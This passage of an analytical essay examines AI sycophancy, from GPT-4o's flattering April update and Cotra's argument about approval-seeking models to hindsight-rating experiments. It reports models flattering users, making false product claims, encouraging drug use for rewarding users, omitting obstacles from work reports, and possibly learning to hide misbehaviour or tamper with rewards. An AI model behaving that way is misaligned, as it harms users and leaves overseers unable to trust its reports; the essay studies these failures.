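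Cotra's sycophantic models "single-mindedly pursue human approval". In one of her examples, a model gives financial advice and earns approval when its customers make a lot of money. It could learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, because the reported returns look excellent until the scheme collapses.

Her argument depends on training data that fit more than one lesson. She imagines a network that learns to recognise "thneebs", made-up objects that share a shape and are all red in the training pictures. People would pick a blue object of the right shape over a red one of the wrong shape, but researchers have found that networks usually go by colour. Both rules fit the training pictures. Similarly, when a user's plan is sound, the response that wins approval is also the one that benefits the user.

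Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," gives another reason to expect trouble. The share of answers that earn a thumbs-up may be a fair guide to quality while a company only tracks it. Once the company trains a model to raise that share, the model can do so in ways that have nothing to do with quality.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why advice is especially vulnerable to this problem. A person who rates advice before acting on it has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot's answer influences that guess. Training on these ratings therefore rewards answers that make people too hopeful.

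### The argument from the April update

Applied to GPT-4o, the argument goes like this:

1. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to serve its users' interests, and its Model Spec ruled out flattery.
2. It trained the April update partly on thumbs clicks, which usually reward helpful answers but sometimes reward flattering ones.
3. The resulting model flattered people, even where this could harm them.
4. Developers will also train more capable systems on human judgements, and those judgements will sometimes reward the wrong thing.
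5. Such systems will therefore learn to pursue approval in place of what people value, and people will find this harder to notice.

Several people have made parts of this argument. Adler told Goldman that sycophancy is a side effect of how developers train models to be helpful and controllable, and that "it's extremely hard to align a model to the precise values you want". *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which argues that companies should train chatbots for long-term well-being, cites OpenAI's rollback as a sign that flattery is not an edge case. Stewart makes the last step of the argument, predicting that later systems will flatter people without their noticing.

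The Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and the company admitted that the model behaved differently. The evidence that users' thumbs ratings caused the flattery is weaker, since OpenAI published no ablation, but the argument doesn't depend on those ratings. Approval would still be the cause if the flattery came from training on head-to-head choices, or if OpenAI picked a flattering version because people came back to it. The argument would lose its support only if the flattery came from something unrelated to approval, such as the fresher data.

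The inference from GPT-4o to more capable systems matters much more. It assumes that the April update had learned to pursue approval, and that faults in how a chatbot talks help predict faults in systems that act on their own.

### A goal or a style?

A system with approval as its goal would adapt its behaviour to each person. It would praise someone who enjoys praise, be blunt with someone who prefers that, and hide a mistake if admitting it would displease the user. A system with only a habitual style would use it whether or not it pleased anyone.

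In most of the April screenshots, GPT-4o's flattery looks like a stylistic habit. It kept flattering a man who was confronting it about its flattery, when a system that was any good at winning approval would have stopped. Meta's assistant, trained on heart reactions, said goodbye to people who had typed gibberish. Working with other models, Vennemeyer and colleagues could raise or lower praise and false agreement separately, which is easier to explain if a model has learned several habits than if it has a single drive behind them all.

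The best evidence for something more like a goal comes from Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users, in which a model encouraged drug use only with the few users who would reward it. But a model could do this by learning to respond differently to different cues, without representing approval at all.

Cotra reports that optimists often doubt that advanced models will have long-term goals. They expect tools, or systems that act mostly out of habit, and think that calling models Saints or Schemers makes them sound too human. Pessimists answer that planning towards a goal is a natural way to do well on many complex tasks, so training will favour it. The April update doesn't show which side is right, because flattering someone in a single reply takes no planning.

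The café owner loses her savings either way, but the distinction matters when a developer tries to correct the fault. Cotra considers a company that catches a sycophantic model doing something bad and gives that behaviour a very low score. The model might become honest, or it might learn to hide its bad behaviour, and she doubts that the company could tell which had happened if the model hid it well enough. Adler had a similar worry about instructions against flattery.

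GPT-5 offers a partial test. It flattered people much less than GPT-4o did, but in the audit by Kirgis and colleagues it pushed back on users only slightly more. Someone who already shares Cotra's worry could take this as a sign that the model has learned to avoid the obvious offence. A simpler explanation is that a penalty on flattery does not reward disagreement. If flattery is a habit, a penalty would weaken it and leave the model's other habits unchanged.

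### From tone to systems that act

Even if GPT-4o had only picked up a bad style, how it did so could matter for other systems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Denison and others that treats sycophancy as a case of specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of its objective but misses the intent. On that account, sycophancy can be a step towards reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that scores it. The April update illustrates only the early step, since it changed what GPT-4o wrote to people and no published account describes the model interfering with its own scoring.

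*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason not to read too much into faults of this kind. Its author is "quite positive" about the alignment of current models but very worried about future ones. The author argues that if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can easily detect, the problem sits at the easy end of a difficulty scale drawn up by the AI researcher Chris Olah, though failing at it would be particularly embarrassing.

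GPT-4o's flattery was easy to detect, since users complained on the day the rollout finished. By the essay's terms, the episode is little evidence of whether the hard problems can be solved. It is more evidence of whether a company will do the easy part, because OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no test for it before launch.

A system's report on a long piece of its own work is a closer parallel than its tone. A report that leaves out the obstacles reads better than one that lists them, and a client who can't check the work may prefer it, much like the café owner, who rates advice before she knows how it will turn out. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles, but it has not said that human ratings caused this.

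### What human feedback gets right

OpenAI's May account supports a less alarming reading, that the company gave its reward signals the wrong weights. If so, a crude stand-in for human values, such as a thumbs-up, does little harm as long as better signals outweigh it, and the remedy is to correct the weights.

Whether this vindicates human feedback depends on where the unexplained primary reward signal came from. If it came from paid raters, one kind of human judgement had been limiting the effect of another. If it came from an automated check, something other than human approval had been limiting the effect of users' ratings. Restoring the old balance would not be enough in either case, since the March version also flattered people.

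Shapira and colleagues doubt that better engineering of the reward model would be enough. They analyse a reward model that has unlimited data and reproduces people's preferences perfectly, and find that sycophancy still grows when those preferences favour it. They conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them, and take this as support for feedback based on explicit rules. But they also write that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy, given a reliable way to detect agreement. They think it matters more whether developers can do this without losing the broader benefits of training on preferences.

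Preference training has large benefits. Anderson and colleagues, who want to change its objective, accept that it works well when people can judge success immediately, as when a model follows instructions, explains something clearly or writes working code. The optimists Cotra describes go further and expect training to find a model that roughly follows the intended spirit, so that one rewarded for honesty on questions people can check will probably also be honest on questions they can't.

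A small calculation shows how approval can be good enough in one kind of conversation and harmful in another. Suppose an answer's chance of a click rises with the sum of its quality and its charm, where charm is anything that wins clicks without helping. A developer has a model write 32 answers and keeps the one with the highest total. Measure quality in units of its own standard deviation, let charm vary *c* times as much, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If both follow bell curves, the quality of the winning answer differs from the average, in expectation, by:

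$$2.07 \times \frac{1+\rho c}{\sqrt{1+2\rho c+c^2}}$$

On average, the best of 32 draws from a bell curve lies 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so that is also the gain from choosing on quality alone.

- If charm varies as much as quality and has no connection with it (*c* = 1, ρ = 0), the winning answer is 1.46 units better than average. Choosing by clicks achieves about 70% of the possible gain.
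- If charm varies twice as much as quality and tends to come at its expense (*c* = 2, ρ = −0.6), the winning answer is 0.26 units worse than average.

The first case could describe someone who wants a spreadsheet formula explained. The second is closer to the café owner, for whom the most charming answer gets her sum wrong. If most conversations resemble the first, a developer can truthfully say that human feedback improves the model on average, even though mistaken users, who most need a good answer, can still get a worse one.

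Sharma and colleagues ran a real version of this selection in *Who's in Charge?*. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out disempowering responses, such as a user asking the chatbot to confirm a dubious claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each prompt, and a standard Anthropic preference model was used to choose among them. Choosing from more candidates did not much change how often the chosen responses were disempowering.

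So this preference model did not show the strong bias that the raw thumbs ratings had suggested. This is some evidence that broader judgements can reduce the bias in those ratings, but only weak evidence that they remove it, because a model that reliably favoured people's interests would have chosen fewer of the bad replies. The automated grader that labelled the responses was also noisy, so the test could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

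The rollback is evidence in favour of human judgement, because complaints, a form of disapproval, corrected a fault that approval had helped to create. But the people complaining had compared screenshots and had time to think, unlike someone clicking thumbs-up on a single reply. The complaints also worked because the flattery was obvious and OpenAI could still replace the model, whereas the March version's milder flattery remained after the complaints.

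### Momentary approval, considered judgement and welfare

Calling a thumbs-up a stand-in assumes that the real target is something else. Many users liked the flattering model, and some fought to get GPT-4o back. If they valued it, a critic has to explain why their ratings aren't evidence of what they value.

One answer is that a person's approval in the moment can differ from their judgement on reflection, and both can differ from what is good for them in the long run. The café owner might give the flattering reply a thumbs-up on Friday. If she saw the correct total on Saturday, she would probably say she would rather have been told it on Friday. Whether she should open a café is a separate question, because she might go ahead with a smaller budget, lose some money and still be glad ten years later that she had tried.

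Some chatbot users describe a gap between what appeals to them in the moment and what they want on reflection. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) draws on accounts from people who turned to chatbots for emotional support. Several called the chatbot a "yes-man", and one said, "I don't want a sycophantic bot". Yet participants who recognised the flattery still felt drawn to it. A developer who counted their return visits would conclude that they liked the flattery, even though they would say the opposite if asked.

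Others, on reflection, endorse the validation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which examines what ChatGPT users wrote about its sycophancy, quotes one who had supported people with severe depression and described the chatbot's validation as healing. For others it was an accessible substitute for therapy. The paper also includes people who said that validation of every position had made ChatGPT's feedback meaningless, and one who wrote, "I can't tell what's real anymore". These people chose to post, so their accounts don't show which experience is more common, but they do show that people asked to reflect will not all give the same answer.

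A third difficulty is that a reply can affect people other than the user who rates it. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when the user had mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone. After reading sycophantic replies, participants were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict. They also preferred the sycophantic models and trusted them more. The other person in the conflict doesn't rate the reply, and even careful reflection by the user may not represent that person's interests.

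Someone has to decide what long-term welfare consists of, even if it looks like the best target. Sharma and colleagues argue that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement, "however well-intentioned", risks disempowering them. If a chatbot talked the café owner out of her plan because it had calculated that employees live longer, it would be pursuing her welfare, but she would have reason to object.

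Considered judgement is the easiest of the three targets to defend, since it leaves the decision with her and requires only that she has the right total when she makes it. It is harder to collect than a click, because a company has to find out what someone would think if they knew the facts, and the flattering answer is often the reason they don't.

### Is long-term satisfaction a better stand-in?

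OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight would help when people find out they were badly advised, but conversations with Claude suggest that many people don't find out.

Sharma and colleagues looked for users who had already acted on disempowering replies, and described two groups of about 50 cases each. Users in one group had sent partners, relatives or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it, with comments such as "I regretted it instantly". Users in the other group had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other false accounts of their lives, and most still believed them. Some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

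The thumbs ratings followed the same division. The share of positive ratings was well below the baseline in conversations that contained signs of regrettable action, and above it where users had adopted false beliefs. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified regrettable actions by the regret that users expressed. They could also see only one conversation at a time, but a survey sent three months later would still miss the harm to users who kept their false beliefs, because someone who still believes that neighbours are watching the house will report being satisfied with the chatbot that agreed.

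People can also stay satisfied while losing something they don't notice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) uses "alignment myopia" for the assumption that what users prefer in the moment reliably indicates what will benefit them. Its evidence includes a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI. Their productivity rose at first, but their expertise gradually eroded. A specialist asked at the end of that year how satisfied they were might have mentioned the time saved but not the lost expertise. Denton and colleagues add that such effects have causes besides training on short-term preferences, including the habits and circumstances people bring to a chatbot.

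Long-term satisfaction is therefore a better stand-in than a click, but it is still a stand-in. How much better depends on how a company measures it. Return visits are the easiest long-term measure to collect, but Anderson and colleagues point out that the best outcome is sometimes less use. A company that relied on return visits would still mostly be measuring enjoyment, just over a longer period.

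A late signal is also harder to learn from. By July, the café owner may have exchanged several hundred messages with ChatGPT about her plan. If she reports that she regrets resigning, a training system has to work out which replies contributed to that decision, which researchers call the credit-assignment problem. Anderson and colleagues argue that when the real outcome is sparse and noisy, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful, which again means clicks and engagement. In early 2025 OpenAI also replaced one version of GPT-4o after about two months and the next after one, so feedback given three months later would often have arrived after the version that gave the advice had been replaced. The company could still use that feedback to train a reward model to predict which kinds of advice people come to regret.

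### Feedback after the outcome

Liang and colleagues found a way to avoid the wait. They simulate what happens after the advice and ask for the rating then. Their method changes what the rating depends on, where *U* is how well things turn out for the user:

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \text{the user's beliefs after the chat}\right]$$

$$\text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \text{an outcome simulated separately}\right]$$

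The chatbot can raise the immediate rating by changing the user's beliefs, but this doesn't raise the hindsight rating if the simulator never sees what the chatbot said. The simulator may be inaccurate, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to distort it. For the café owner, a simulator would multiply 200 by $4, show her a first day's takings of $800 and then ask what she thought of the advice.

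The researchers tested this on chatbots that advised people about shopping, restaurants and university courses. In the shopping version, only the chatbot could see a table of three products with their prices and eight features. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings, so no real person's feedback went into the training. When a simulated customer needed a television with 8K resolution, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of the three had it, while the model trained on hindsight ratings correctly said that none did.

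Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for the shopping task. Each rated the chatbot twice, once after deciding whether to buy and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate. The researchers also calculated a true utility, which was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. For a suitable product, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable product was available for $1,000 scored 0.8.

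| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The chatbots are equally good judged by the first row alone, so an A/B test that counted thumbs-ups would probably not have told them apart, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The result also clearly demonstrates Goodhart's law. People's immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but there was no significant correlation for the one trained on immediate ratings, so training on those ratings had made them useless as a measure of utility.

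The gain from hindsight training carried over only slightly to sycophancy in general. On a separate benchmark where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700 and the one trained on hindsight 0.667. The shopping task was also unusually well suited to the method, because whether a product has 8K resolution is a matter of fact and the experimenters told participants what to want. Nobody can look up the result of leaving a marriage, and a simulator's guess about it would include somebody's view of what makes a good marriage. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with long-term, complex consequences will need more elaborate simulations. If the chatbot also changes what a person wants, a rating given in hindsight will reflect the new wants.

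Anderson and colleagues would collect outcomes from consenting real people, through follow-up questions days or weeks later and established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Two randomised trials that Sharma and colleagues cite have already measured well-being after sustained use of AI, and neither found a discernible long-term benefit. For training, Anderson and colleagues suggest three signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as keeping emotional support separate from endorsement. The second uses a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by the regret or clarity that people report afterwards.

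All of these except the last rely on a prediction of the outcome, and a chat model trained hard against a prediction can learn the prediction's errors, as version 12 of Meta's role-play characters did. The comparisons of whole conversations use real outcomes, but few people will provide them, and those who do may not resemble other users.

Anderson and colleagues also respond to the charge of paternalism by proposing to leave the ordinary chatbot as it is and offer a separate mode for people who want to be challenged. Users could choose a "concierge" that does what they ask, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that pushes back, and they could always overrule it. They acknowledge that defaults and labels would still steer people. An optional coach would suit the café owner if she suspected her figures needed checking. Someone who is sure of the $8,000 would have no reason to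 switch it on, and would still be talking to a model trained on approval.
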